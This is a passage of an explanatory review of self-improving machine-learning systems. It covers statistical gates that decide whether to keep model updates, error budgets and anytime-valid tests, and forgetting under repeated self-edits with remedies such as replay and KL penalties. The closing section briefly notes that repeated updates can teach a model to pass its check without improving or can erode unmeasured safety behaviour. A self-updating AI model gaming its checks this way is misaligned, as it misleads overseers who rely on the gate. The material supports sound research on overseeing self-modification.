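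A few repeat evaluations may not be enough. When Xu and colleagues estimated the frozen model's expansion rate at a threshold of two from only four of their eleven evaluations, the result ranged from 0.022 to 0.098 depending on which four they used. They needed nine evaluations to stay within 0.02 of the estimate from all eleven. These repeats required no extra computation because all their training runs started from the same model. In a series of updates, new baseline tests are needed only when a candidate is accepted and becomes the new incumbent. A single evaluation takes about 149,000 answers, with 128 for each of the 1,163 problems.

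However, a gate can save money on repeated training runs. Researchers need several runs to judge a method because results can vary between runs. Majority-vote training, for example, improved the model in one run and harmed it in two others. A gate only has to test the current candidate. If a lucky run has produced a better model, the gain is real, and the gate can keep that model whether or not the method would succeed again.

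## How much evidence should an update need before it is kept?

A gate measures each candidate on a limited number of problems, so a useless update sometimes passes because of a lucky score. The more updates a system tries, the more often this happens. A stricter gate accepts fewer useless updates, but it needs more test problems and rejects more real improvements.

### Five acceptance rules

The pump manual example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that, on the 200 questions, edit A fixed 20 answers and broke 8, edit B fixed 8 and broke 10, and edit C fixed 12 and broke 8. Here are five possible rules, from the loosest to the strictest:

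| Keep the edit if … | A: +6 points | B: −1 point | C: +2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is at most 1 point worse | keep | keep | keep |
| it scores higher at all | keep | reject | keep |
| it gains more than 3 points | keep | reject | reject |
| it passes a significance test at 5% | keep | reject | reject |
| it passes under a 5% error budget for the whole series | keep only if it is the first candidate tested | reject | reject |

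The significance test treats the changed answers as coin tosses, as in the earlier calculation for edit C, which gave about 25%. Edit A changed 28 answers, and a fair coin tossed 28 times gives 20 or more heads only 1.8% of the time, below the 5% limit. The three-point margin happens to lead to the same decisions, but it doesn't adjust for the number of questions, even though chance often produces a three-point gain on 50 questions and almost never on 5,000.

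According to earlier work cited in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a rule that accepts any rise in score keeps about 60% of updates that have no real effect. A test that requires a gain of about two standard errors would keep only 2.5% of them.

The loosest rule is sometimes justified, because an update may be worth keeping if it makes the model faster or better at something else. But both this rule and a significance test can fail badly over a series of updates.

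### Forty useless updates

Suppose a system proposes forty updates that have no effect on accuracy and tests each one independently at the 5% significance level. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and on average it will accept two. A false acceptance becomes more likely than not after 14 updates.

Forty is a realistic number, since Zhang and Li's system produced that many candidates in five generations.

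If developers know in advance that there will be forty tests, they can run each one at a significance level of 0.05/40, or 0.125%, which keeps the total risk of a false positive below 5%. This correction doesn't work for a system that runs indefinitely, because the number of tests isn't fixed.

### Twenty small losses

A gate that tolerates small losses can let them add up, even if it measures accuracy perfectly. If each of twenty updates lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, a rule that allows a one-point loss from the last accepted version will accept all twenty, and the model will lose 16 points.

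Comparing every candidate with the original model prevents this. The first update still passes, but the second would bring the total loss to 1.6 points, so the gate rejects it. No matter how many updates follow, the model never ends up more than one point below its starting score.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. Some trials only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares its drug with the most recently approved one, the standard can slip a little each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval, but it had begun to consider letting manufacturers make updates under a plan agreed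 in advance.

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval rules for such a plan. They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each proposal lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each update was acceptable alone, but each pair of updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first, then alternately worsened and improved.

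| What the rule compares a proposal with | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, mixed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (keeps the first model) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All approved models, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version with the latest model allowed a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing it with the first model prevented most of that loss, but allowed earlier gains to be lost in the second simulation. If a model has improved from 70% to 80%, a later version that scores 72% still beats the original. Comparing each new version with every approved model avoided both problems.

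Feng and colleagues run the comparisons from the oldest model to the newest and stop at the first failure, so no comparison needs a separate error allowance. A bad candidate is wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. If each comparison uses a 5% test, the chance of this is at most 5%, however many comparisons there are.

These results depend on stable test data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual methods for limiting errors over a series work only if all the data come from the same distribution. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the ranking of the models changed over time, and the rule that compared proposals with all approved models ended with a sensitivity of 63%. Keeping the first model would have given 77%. A language model could face a similar problem if its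 users began to ask different kinds of questions.

### An error budget for the whole series

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that limits the risk of false acceptance over a series of any length. It requires statistical evidence where the original Gödel machine requires a proof. Each attempt has five steps:

1. The system produces candidates and may screen them on development problems by any method.
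2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves an error level αₖ for the attempt. The number k counts all attempts so far, including failed ones.
4. It draws fresh problems and gives each one to both models. The difference Xᵢ is 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise.
5. It installs the candidate if the test passes at level αₖ and otherwise keeps the incumbent. The next proposals start from whichever model is then in use.

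Screening and confirmation need different draws because the best of several candidates may have won partly by luck. A single useless edit has a 1.8% chance of doing as well as edit A, but the chance that the best of three would do so is about 5%. Both models answer the same problems, as in the paired test that Fan and colleagues used.

The error levels shrink as the number of attempts grows:

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

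Here δ is the acceptable risk for the whole series. If δ is 5%, the first attempt is tested at 2.5%, the second at 0.83% and the tenth at 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K terms sum to 1 − 1/(K + 1), so the levels never add up to more than δ. A result as strong as edit A's 1.8% would therefore pass on the first attempt but not on any later one.

The proof is short. Let Hₖ mean that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and let Aₖ mean that the gate accepts it. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, the test on fresh problems keeps the probability of both together at or below αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

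P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ Σ P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ Σ αₖ ≤ δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent. This matters because each accepted update influences the proposals that follow it.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted update raises the true score. In that case each model is better than all the earlier ones, which rules out the 16-point slide. A gate that requires real improvement can therefore safely compare each candidate with the latest incumbent.

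The guarantee applies only to the average score that the gate measures, and only while the problems come from the same distribution. The model can still lose many individual abilities after an accepted update. The system must also protect the test and the count of attempts from the candidates. If a restart reset k to 1, the system would use the same budget twice.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

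A large improvement takes fewer test problems to detect than a small one, so checking the results regularly and stopping early would save money. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because every extra check makes a good result by chance more likely. Wu and colleagues use an *anytime-valid* test, which keeps its error rate no matter how often the gate checks the results.

The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on the candidate at each problem. After n problems, the gambler has

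Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ).

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, and the expected amount of money never grows. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as Eₙ reaches 1/αₖ.

The best stake depends on the size of the gain, which nobody knows beforehand. Wu and colleagues therefore allow the gambler to divide the money among several stakes from the start:

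Eₙ = Σⱼ wⱼ Πᵢ (1 + λⱼXᵢ),

where the shares wⱼ add up to 1.

On the first attempt with δ at 5%, the gambler needs 40 units. With a stake of 0.25, each problem that only the candidate solves multiplies the money by 1.25, and each that only the incumbent solves multiplies it by 0.75. After 30 wins and 10 losses, the gambler has about 45 units and the gate accepts. Edit A's 20 wins and 8 losses produce fewer than 9 units, and no other fixed stake would have produced more than 15. The one-off coin-toss test would have accepted Edit A's result at this level, so a test that can stop at any time may not accept moderately strong evidence that a one-off test would.

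### What the budget achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The score was the share of 36 curves for which the estimate came within 0.001 of the right answer. Each run made 40 proposals to change the number of intervals. Screening used 8 paired tasks per proposal, and confirmation used up to 1,024. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs:

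| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a fresh test at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a fresh test under the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone made many mistakes but ended less than two points behind the full method, which used about nine times as many tests. The gap was probably small because later proposals could repair the damage. With only seven settings to choose from, the program could easily return to a good one. When Wu and colleagues required estimates to be within 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes, and confirmation tripled the number of tests without improving the score.

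The shared budget made no difference here, because a fresh test at 5% for each update was equally safe. In a second simulation, which mixed useful, useless and harmful proposals, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless updates. Even without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful update.

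The budget also blocked useful updates. When the largest available gains were fairly small, the gate accepted an average of 0.3 useful updates per run, compared with 1.3 without the budget. With larger gains, the averages were closer, at 5.0 with the budget and 5.4 without it.

The 4% rate is far below the 87% calculated earlier, which assumed that every proposal is useless and that every test makes errors as often as its limit permits. In each run, only about 12 of the 40 proposals were useless, and screening stopped roughly two thirds of those. The anytime-valid test then let through about 1% of the remaining useless ones, although its limit was 5%.

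*PACE* (2026) argues against correcting for the number of rounds. Its gate runs an anytime-valid test at the same significance level for every update. When tested with a correction across rounds, the gate was so strict that it sometimes missed the only real improvement. *PACE* acknowledges that its method does not limit the risk over a whole run. It also reuses the same test data from round to round, which makes a formal guarantee harder to obtain.

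The simulations by Wu and colleagues partly support this argument. Most of the benefit came from testing candidates on fresh data, and the shared budget added little. The case for a budget is stronger when a system makes hundreds of attempts, or when even a useless update could do harm that the test doesn't measure.

### A run with a real neural network

Wu and colleagues also ran two attempts with an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. In each attempt, they made three copies of the current model, trained each at a different learning rate and used development images to pick the best. They then used the coin-toss test to compare that copy with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

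In the first attempt, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954. The gate accepted this gain of 11.9 points, and the new model became the starting point for the next attempt. The second candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but in the confirmation it alone was right on 401 draws and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it. The sample was large enough that, at the same rate of disagreement, a real gain of 0.43 points would have passed about nine times in ten.

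On a third set of 12,804 images, the accepted update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%. The rejected candidate scored only 0.04 points higher than its parent. Each confirmation took about 32 seconds, while training the three copies took over an hour.

The second attempt drew from the same pool of images as the first. Wu and colleagues prove that reusing the pool is valid as long as the draws are new and random, but the guarantee covers accuracy only on that pool. A long series of updates could adapt to the pool without improving on other images.

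The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to tell whether the budget controls errors over a long series. The first gain was so large that almost any rule would have accepted it, and the second candidate would also have failed an ordinary test at the 5% level.

The original version of the paper reported further gains, but Wu and colleagues no longer count some of them as confirmed in their 2026 revision. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average gain was 2.35 points over 25 paired runs, but the reported lower bound was about −80 points.

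None of these experiments updates a language model.

### The price of confirming a small gain

Wu and colleagues give a number of paired examples that is always sufficient for a simple test with a fixed sample size. If μ is the true gain and β the acceptable chance of missing it, the gate needs more than

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

examples. For a gain of 2 points, μ is 0.02, so 2/μ² is 5,000. With δ at 5%, the first attempt has α₁ = 0.025. An 80% chance of detecting the gain means β = 0.2. The bracket is then (1.92 + 1.27)², or about 10.2, which gives roughly 51,000 examples. At the tenth attempt, the bracket rises to 16.3 and the number to 82,000.

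| True gain | First attempt | 10th attempt | 40th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 5,700 | 9,100 | 11,200 |
| 2 points | 51,000 | 82,000 | 101,000 |
| 1 point | 203,000 | 327,000 | 404,000 |

Both models must answer every example, and the gate still misses one in five real gains. The number of examples needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the number of attempts. It doubles from the first attempt to the fortieth, but quadruples if the gain is half as large.

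Other tests may need far fewer examples, because this formula assumes the worst case, where the two models disagree on almost every problem. An update usually changes only a small share of the answers. Suppose it changes 6% of the answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, for the same net gain of 2 points. By a standard approximation, a paired test then needs about 2,000 examples at the first attempt and 4,300 at the tenth. An anytime-valid test can also stop early if the gain is larger than expected.

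Most experiments in this field use fewer than 2,000 problems. In Zhang and Li's system, the test for keeping updates used 500 problems and accepted a measured gain of 0.1 points, which is normally far too small for this kind of test to confirm.

If a gate never increases its sample size, the shrinking error levels eventually make acceptance almost impossible. Feng and colleagues call this problem *alpha-death*. They avoid it by limiting errors only within a moving window of recent updates, which gives up the guarantee for the whole series. Larger samples also solve the problem, and the required size grows slowly. By the formula above, the thousandth attempt needs less than three times as many examples as the first.

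### Two later gates for agents

Two papers from 2026 apply similar ideas to agents that rewrite their own *harness* (the prompts, tools and code around a language model). The model's weights stay fixed, but the problem of deciding which updates to keep is much the same.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds directly on the gate by Wu and colleagues. Its system, SEA, adds a correction for the possibility that an edit changes the situations the agent will later face. SEA takes a lower bound on the paired gain, subtracts a penalty based on how far the edit shifts the distribution of scores, and accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. The schedule of error levels has no fixed end, and the gate can reject edits indefinitely.

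Sengupta doesn't prove that this combination is safe. The penalty's size depends on a constant that developers have to choose, because the system can't reliably estimate it while running. The tolerance could also allow a series of small losses, since the gate compares each edit only with the current agent.

The experiment provides little evidence about how well the gate works, because the gate accepted no edits. On 52 software-repair problems, the agent with this gate solved 36, more than any other configuration, while a control without it solved 29. Since the gate had changed nothing, Sengupta attributes the high result to chance. A developer who saw only the scores might have credited the gate with seven extra solutions. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, while all the other scheduled components together took 7 minutes.

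Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use separate requirements for tasks that the agent fails and tasks that it already solves. They call the approach Safe Harness in an earlier version. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails, L the amount that changes on those tasks add to the overall score, and D the average size of the change on the other tasks, counting gains and losses alike. Then

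overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and an edit repairs a quarter of those, so L is 10 points. If D is 5 points, the edit can lose at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points on the 60% of tasks the agent already passes, which leaves an overall gain of at least 7 points. The gate accepts an edit only if L is large enough and D small enough to guarantee a gain after allowing for measurement error. Cai and colleagues also divide an error budget among the rounds so that, with high probability, the total gain is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed for each accepted edit.

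This rule becomes too strict for a good agent. If the agent fails only 4% of its tasks, even a perfect repair adds 4 points. If the score on the other 96% may change by up to 5 points, the rule subtracts a possible loss of 4.8 points and rejects every edit. Cai and colleagues propose subtracting only the losses measured by the gate, plus a margin for error. This alternative can accept improvements that the first rule rejects, but it still requires many test runs when the agent is close to a perfect score. They prove that, for any testing method, the worst-case number of runs grows at least in inverse proportion to the distance from that score.

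Cai and colleagues tried a related rule on DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems. The agent produced 288 outputs. The gate tested the valid edits among them on 48 problems in each of four settings and accepted two edits. But when the researchers evaluated the edits on separate problems, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them.

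The gate rejected one edit with an estimated L of 14.6 points because 48 problems were too few to confirm the required 5; the lower bound was only 3.8. Further runs confirmed that the edit improved the overall score by at least 5.6 points on the separate problems.

The share of good edits is uncertain because it is based on only three runs for each of 56 problems. When Cai and colleagues repeated the tests for the three edits with the strongest results, they could confirm only one. The target was also very loose on tasks the agent already solved, since it allowed an average change of up to 50 points. An edit can meet this target and still lower the overall score unless the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks.

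## Why do repeated updates erase earlier abilities, and what limits the loss?

A gate can reject an update that damages earlier abilities, but that doesn't make the next update less likely to do damage. If almost every update does some damage, a strict gate will eventually stop the model from learning. The training step causes the damage, so most remedies change how the model trains.

### Two tasks that share a weight

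Suppose a tiny network has two weights, u and v. It answers an old question with u and a new question with u + v, so both answers depend on u. The right answers are 1 and 3. The network starts with u = 1 and v = 0, so it gets the old question right and the new one wrong.

Training on the new question alone minimizes the loss

L_new = ½(u + v − 3)².

The derivative with respect to either weight is u + v − 3, which starts at −2. Each training step therefore raises u and v by the same amount, and training ends at u = 2 and v = 1. The network now answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the old one has changed from 1 to 2.

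The network could have answered both questions correctly with u = 1 and v = 2. But L_new is zero wherever u + v = 3, whether or not u stays at 1. The same thing happens in a language model with billions of weights. Training on a pump manual also changes weights that the model uses for other subjects, and the loss on the manual doesn't measure the effect on those subjects.

### SEAL's test on a series of passages

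Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL eight new passages in a row. For each passage, the model wrote a self-edit and trained on it, and the next update started from the changed weights. After every update, the researchers retested the model on all the passages it had seen. This produced 36 accuracy scores, plus eight from the original model.

Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although the model never collapsed completely. Each accuracy has a standard error between 2.1 and 4.1 points, so two of them could differ by up to about 8 points by chance. The evidence for forgetting is therefore the general decline across the series rather than any single drop.

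A longer series did much more damage. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, applied their own version of SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row. At the end, the model answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages correctly, compared with 28.2% for a model that had never trained on any of them. Right after an update, it answered only 13.7% correctly on the passage it had just trained on, so the updates had damaged more than its memory of particular passages. The two experiments used different versions of Qwen2.5-7B and different training settings, so the length of the series may not be the only reason for the difference.

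SEAL's reward could not have prevented this, because it depends only on the questions about the current passage. The inner loop's learning rate may have made it worse. For single passages, Zweiger and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002 and chose 0.001, the second highest. A high learning rate helps a model learn one passage quickly but also tends to increase forgetting.

### Training on old material as well

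The most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes old material into the new training data. The loss becomes

L = L_new + λ L_old,

where λ sets how much the old material counts. In the small example, L_old is ½(u − 1)². The total loss is then zero only at u = 1 and v = 2, so training moves toward the solution that answers both questions.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested replay on a series of six tasks. When the model trained only on the current task, it kept 19.3% of its recall of the first task after five later updates. When half of the training material came from earlier tasks, it kept 84.8%, and its recall of the second task ended slightly higher than it had been right after learning. With replay, however, the model learned one of the tasks less well.

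It is not clear that mixing old passages into the training material would still work after a hundred updates. If half of the material is old and the model has already learned 100 passages, each old passage gets only 0.5% of the training. Keeping the amount of training on each old passage constant would make every update take more compute than the last.

Replay also requires the original training data, which a developer may not have. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model generate substitute examples. They trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in a row: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Accuracy on those tasks collapsed when the model trained without these examples, but did not measurably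 fall when it trained with them.

The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues prompted it with only the marker that opens a text, and it produced text resembling its original training data, such as the start of a scientific article or a computer program. But generated text can contain the model's own mistakes, and this risk is greater when many rounds of training build on that text.

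### When the model is full

Replay can't prevent the loss if no set of weights answers every question correctly. Suppose the small network's answer to a third question is v, and the right answer is 5. To get all three right, it would need u = 1, u + v = 3 and v = 5, which is impossible, so learning the third answer means losing one of the others.

Marek and colleagues found the same limit in a language model with six million weights. They trained one version on about 20 tokens per weight and another on about 17,000, then trained both on Spanish while using replay to protect their English. The first version improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second had little spare capacity, so it could improve in Spanish only by losing some English.

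This matters because developers often train small models for a long time to make them cheap to run. According to Marek and colleagues, developers have trained some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. A self-editing system based on such a model may forget old material even if its training method is sound.

### A penalty for moving away from the old model

Replay with ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the old text. An alternative is to penalize any change in its predictions on that text. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the old model gives each possible next token x the probability p(x) and the new model gives it q(x), the divergence is

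KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The KL divergence between the old and new models is zero if their probabilities match exactly and grows as they move apart. Suppose the old model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, and the new model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits.

When the old model wrote the replay text, the penalty and ordinary training on that text push the weights in the same direction on average. The penalty is less noisy because it uses the old model's probabilities for every possible token, while ordinary training uses only the token that appears in the text.

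The difference is larger when the text comes from another source. Marek and colleagues trained the Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The original training data was not public, so in one version they substituted data from another model. With the KL penalty, the model forgot almost nothing. Ordinary training on the substitute data made it forget more than training on Verilog alone, probably because it also had to learn the substitute data.

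A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but the model then needs proportionally more training steps to learn the new material. Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting, which can make up for some of the time that replay adds. The KL penalty requires more computation because the program must also compute the old model's predictions.

### Training on the model's own answers

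Reinforcement learning often forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, even without replay or a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained a model with three billion weights on one task at a time, using dozens of settings, and measured its earlier abilities with six general tests. The models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task and kept nearly all of their earlier performance. Fine-tuned models that reached similar accuracy on the new task lost much more, especially when trained on maths.

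Reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in a familiar style 60% of the time, a correct answer in an unusual style 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, the familiar style rises to 86% and the unusual style to 14%. This is the smallest change that removes all the wrong answers, about 0.5 bits as measured by KL(new ‖ old). Training the model to copy correct examples from a person who always used the unusual style would also make every answer correct, but it would change the model by 3.3 bits.

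This advantage of reinforcement learning doesn't seem to come from pushing the model away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning. A version that learned from good and bad answers written in advance forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

They also found that forgetting could be predicted from the KL divergence between the old and new models on the *new* task. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image experiment. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. So keeping the outputs close to the old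 model's seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

This relationship is useful for a self-editing system because the system can measure the divergence without any old data. But Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a change on the new task should predict damage elsewhere. Each of their models also learned only one new task, so the relationship may not hold over a long series of updates.

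SEAL's outer loop is close to on-policy, since it trains the proposer on its own successful self-edits. The inner loop is less so, because the model writes a self-edit with the passage in its prompt, then trains to produce the same sentences without the passage. If the pump's pressure limit is new to the model, those sentences will be unlikely before training. On-policy reinforcement learning can't easily replace this step, because the model would have to guess the limit before it could earn a reward.

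### Shrinking edits that change too much

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added a limit to SEAL's inner loop. If a LoRA update exceeds the limit, their program multiplies it by a number between 0.1 and 1, looking for the largest version that stays within bounds. If even the smallest version fails, the program rejects the update. They compared three kinds of limit, each in 12 series of eight edits:

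- **Accuracy.** The loss of correct answers about earlier passages.
- **Confidence.** The drop in the probability the model assigns to its own answers.
- **KL divergence.** The change in the model's predictions, measured on text that the updated model writes.

The table compares the final model with the original one on the eight passages:

| Limit | Average change in accuracy | Total KL divergence, bits per token |
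|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10 points | +4.1 points | 1.46 |
| Accuracy, 7 points | +5.0 points | 1.39 |
| Confidence, 0.08 bits per token | +2.7 points | 1.35 |
| Confidence, 0.06 bits per token | +1.8 points | 1.84 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits per token | +1.9 points | 1.56 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits per token | −2.5 points | 1.46 |

Hoy and Celik report a cumulative improvement of 40% for the best version, but this is the sum of the gains on eight passages, which average 5 points. The accuracy on each passage has a standard error of roughly 5 to 10 points, so many of the differences between limits could be due to chance.

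The program shrank edits far more often than it rejected them. With the 7-point limit on accuracy, it shrank 41 of the 84 edits it checked and rejected none. Hoy and Celik didn't run a series without any limit, so their results can't show how much forgetting the limits prevented.

Measuring lost accuracy directly worked best, which makes sense because accuracy is what the system is supposed to protect. But this measure can be coarse early in a series. If each passage has five questions, one lost answer after the first passage is a loss of 20 points. A 7-point limit therefore allows no net loss until the model has learned three passages.

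### Changing only unused directions

Another approach, from *model editing*, leaves old answers unchanged by restricting how the weights can change. Model editing changes individual facts in a language model, and many of its methods treat a weight matrix W as a lookup table. An input vector k, the key, represents a subject, and the output Wk represents the information stored about it. If the columns of K₀ are the keys of facts to preserve and the columns of V₀ are the corresponding outputs, then WK₀ = V₀.

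*AlphaEdit* (2024) multiplies each update Δ by a projection matrix P chosen so that PK₀ = 0. As *EvoEdit* (2025) sets out, the preserved outputs then stay the same:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = V₀.

In the small network, W is the row (u, v). The old question has the key (1, 0) because its answer is u, and the new one has the key (1, 1). The projection removes any change to u and keeps changes to v. Training on the new question then ends at u = 1 and v = 2, without using the old question's answer.

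To compute P, the program finds the directions that the stored keys don't use, called the *null space*. With many stored facts, almost every direction gets some use, so the program sets a low threshold and treats directions below it as unused. It computes P once and can reuse it for every later edit.

Because of the threshold, PK₀ is close to zero but not exactly zero, so each edit introduces a small error, and these errors can add up to serious damage. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this over 2,000 consecutive edits to a Llama model with eight billion weights. The edits disturbed stored knowledge more and more as the series went on, often more than older methods without a projection did.

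The projection also protects only what the sample contains. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that the null space is limited in size and comes from a fixed sample of facts. That sample does not include facts added by earlier edits. AlphaEdit penalizes changes to those facts separately, and it also penalizes large updates in general. *FisherEdit* (2026) raises the possibility that this general penalty, not the projection, accounts for much of the protection.

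Zweiger and colleagues suggest null-space edits as a remedy for forgetting in SEAL, but the two methods are not easy to combine. AlphaEdit, a null-space method, calculates a change for facts with known keys. SEAL trains several matrices on whole sentences, so it would need a projection for each matrix and a sample that covers everything worth keeping.

### Updating fewer layers

A system can also keep each passage in its own LoRA adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. No adapter can then overwrite another, but the system has to pick the right one for every question, and some questions may require several. If it merges the adapters instead, their small size doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its earlier abilities. In an experiment by Marek and colleagues with a model of 205 million weights, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and still forgot more.

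Wang and colleagues tried restricting each merged update to part of the model. In their method, SCoL, the proposer reads a passage and lists up to ten of the model's 28 layers. The inner loop trains LoRA adapters on those layers only and merges them. The self-edit is therefore the choice of layers, while the training text is the same for every method in the comparison. These are the results after 100 passages in a row:

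| Updates | Accuracy right after learning a passage | Final accuracy on earlier passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL-style, no choice of layers | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL, reward ignores forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL, reward subtracts forgetting | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Updating the last ten layers every time prevented almost as much forgetting as the best version of SCoL, so most of the improvement over SEAL-style updates doesn't require a trained proposer. The proposer's main advantage was that the model learned new passages better.

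### A reward that subtracts losses

The last row of the table is the closest thing to SEAL with a reward for retention. During training, SCoL processes 50 passages in a row. For each one, the current model proposes ten choices of layers, and the outer loop tests all ten candidates. The reward for a candidate at passage t is

r = aₜ − (λ / (t − 1)) Σ (bₛ − aₛ),

where the sum covers all earlier passages s. Here aₜ is the candidate's accuracy on the new passage, aₛ is its accuracy on an earlier one, and bₛ is the accuracy the model had on that passage right after learning it. If a candidate scores 40% on the new passage and has lost an average of 5 points on the earlier ones, its reward is 35 points with λ = 1.

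The outer loop merges the best candidate into the model, so the next proposals come from the updated model. After the 50 passages, it returns to the starting weights and trains the model from there to make higher-reward choices more often. In the final evaluation, the model makes only one choice per passage, and the system always keeps it.

Subtracting losses raised final accuracy on earlier passages from 14.6% to 20.5%. With standard errors of 1.6 and 1.3 points, this is probably a real improvement. But after 100 updates, accuracy was still well below the 28.2% the model scored before any updates.

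Repeated updates may erase earlier abilities partly because the reward counts the *average* loss over earlier passages rather than the total. With λ = 1, an edit that gains 10 points on the new passage and loses 5 on each of 49 old ones still raises the reward, although the model loses 245 points in total on the old passages. A λ that grows with the number of earlier passages would count the total loss instead.

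The training settings may also be partly responsible for the low accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 100 passages together, it reached 26.5%, which was also below the untouched model's accuracy. Zweiger and colleagues had raised accuracy to 43.8% by training on 200 passages together. Better settings might therefore improve the results without changing the reward.

SCoL did better in a second experiment, which fed the model long documents in pieces of 2,048 tokens. The reward in this experiment used the probabilities the model assigned to new and earlier pieces, so it needed no questions. For documents that took 16 to 32 updates, SCoL scored 37.0%, compared with 29.5% for the original model without the document and 23.0% for sequential training on all layers. But there were only 20 such documents, so the 7.5-point lead over the original model amounts to one or two questions.

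Training the proposer further didn't solve the problem either. After two rounds, the model chose 82 different sets of layers for 100 passages, but after four rounds it chose only five. In a version that could select parts of layers, accuracy on newly learned passages fell to 6.7% after the third round.

Checking for forgetting also takes more computation as the series grows, because each candidate has to answer the questions about every earlier passage. With five questions per passage and ten candidates, 50 passages require about 64,000 answers, compared with 2,500 if only the new passage is tested each time. One round took about 4.3 hours, and the system can't process passages in parallel because each update starts from the previous one. *CAMR* (2026) trains a component that controls replay, rewarding it for new learning and retention, with a penalty for the resources used in training but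 not for those used to check for forgetting.

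## How do repeated updates drift into worse behaviour, and what prevents it?

Replay and similar remedies protect what a model learned earlier. But repeated updates can also make the model worse at the task it is training on, teach it to pass the check without improving, or weaken safety behaviour that the loop doesn't measure.

### Scores that rise and then collapse

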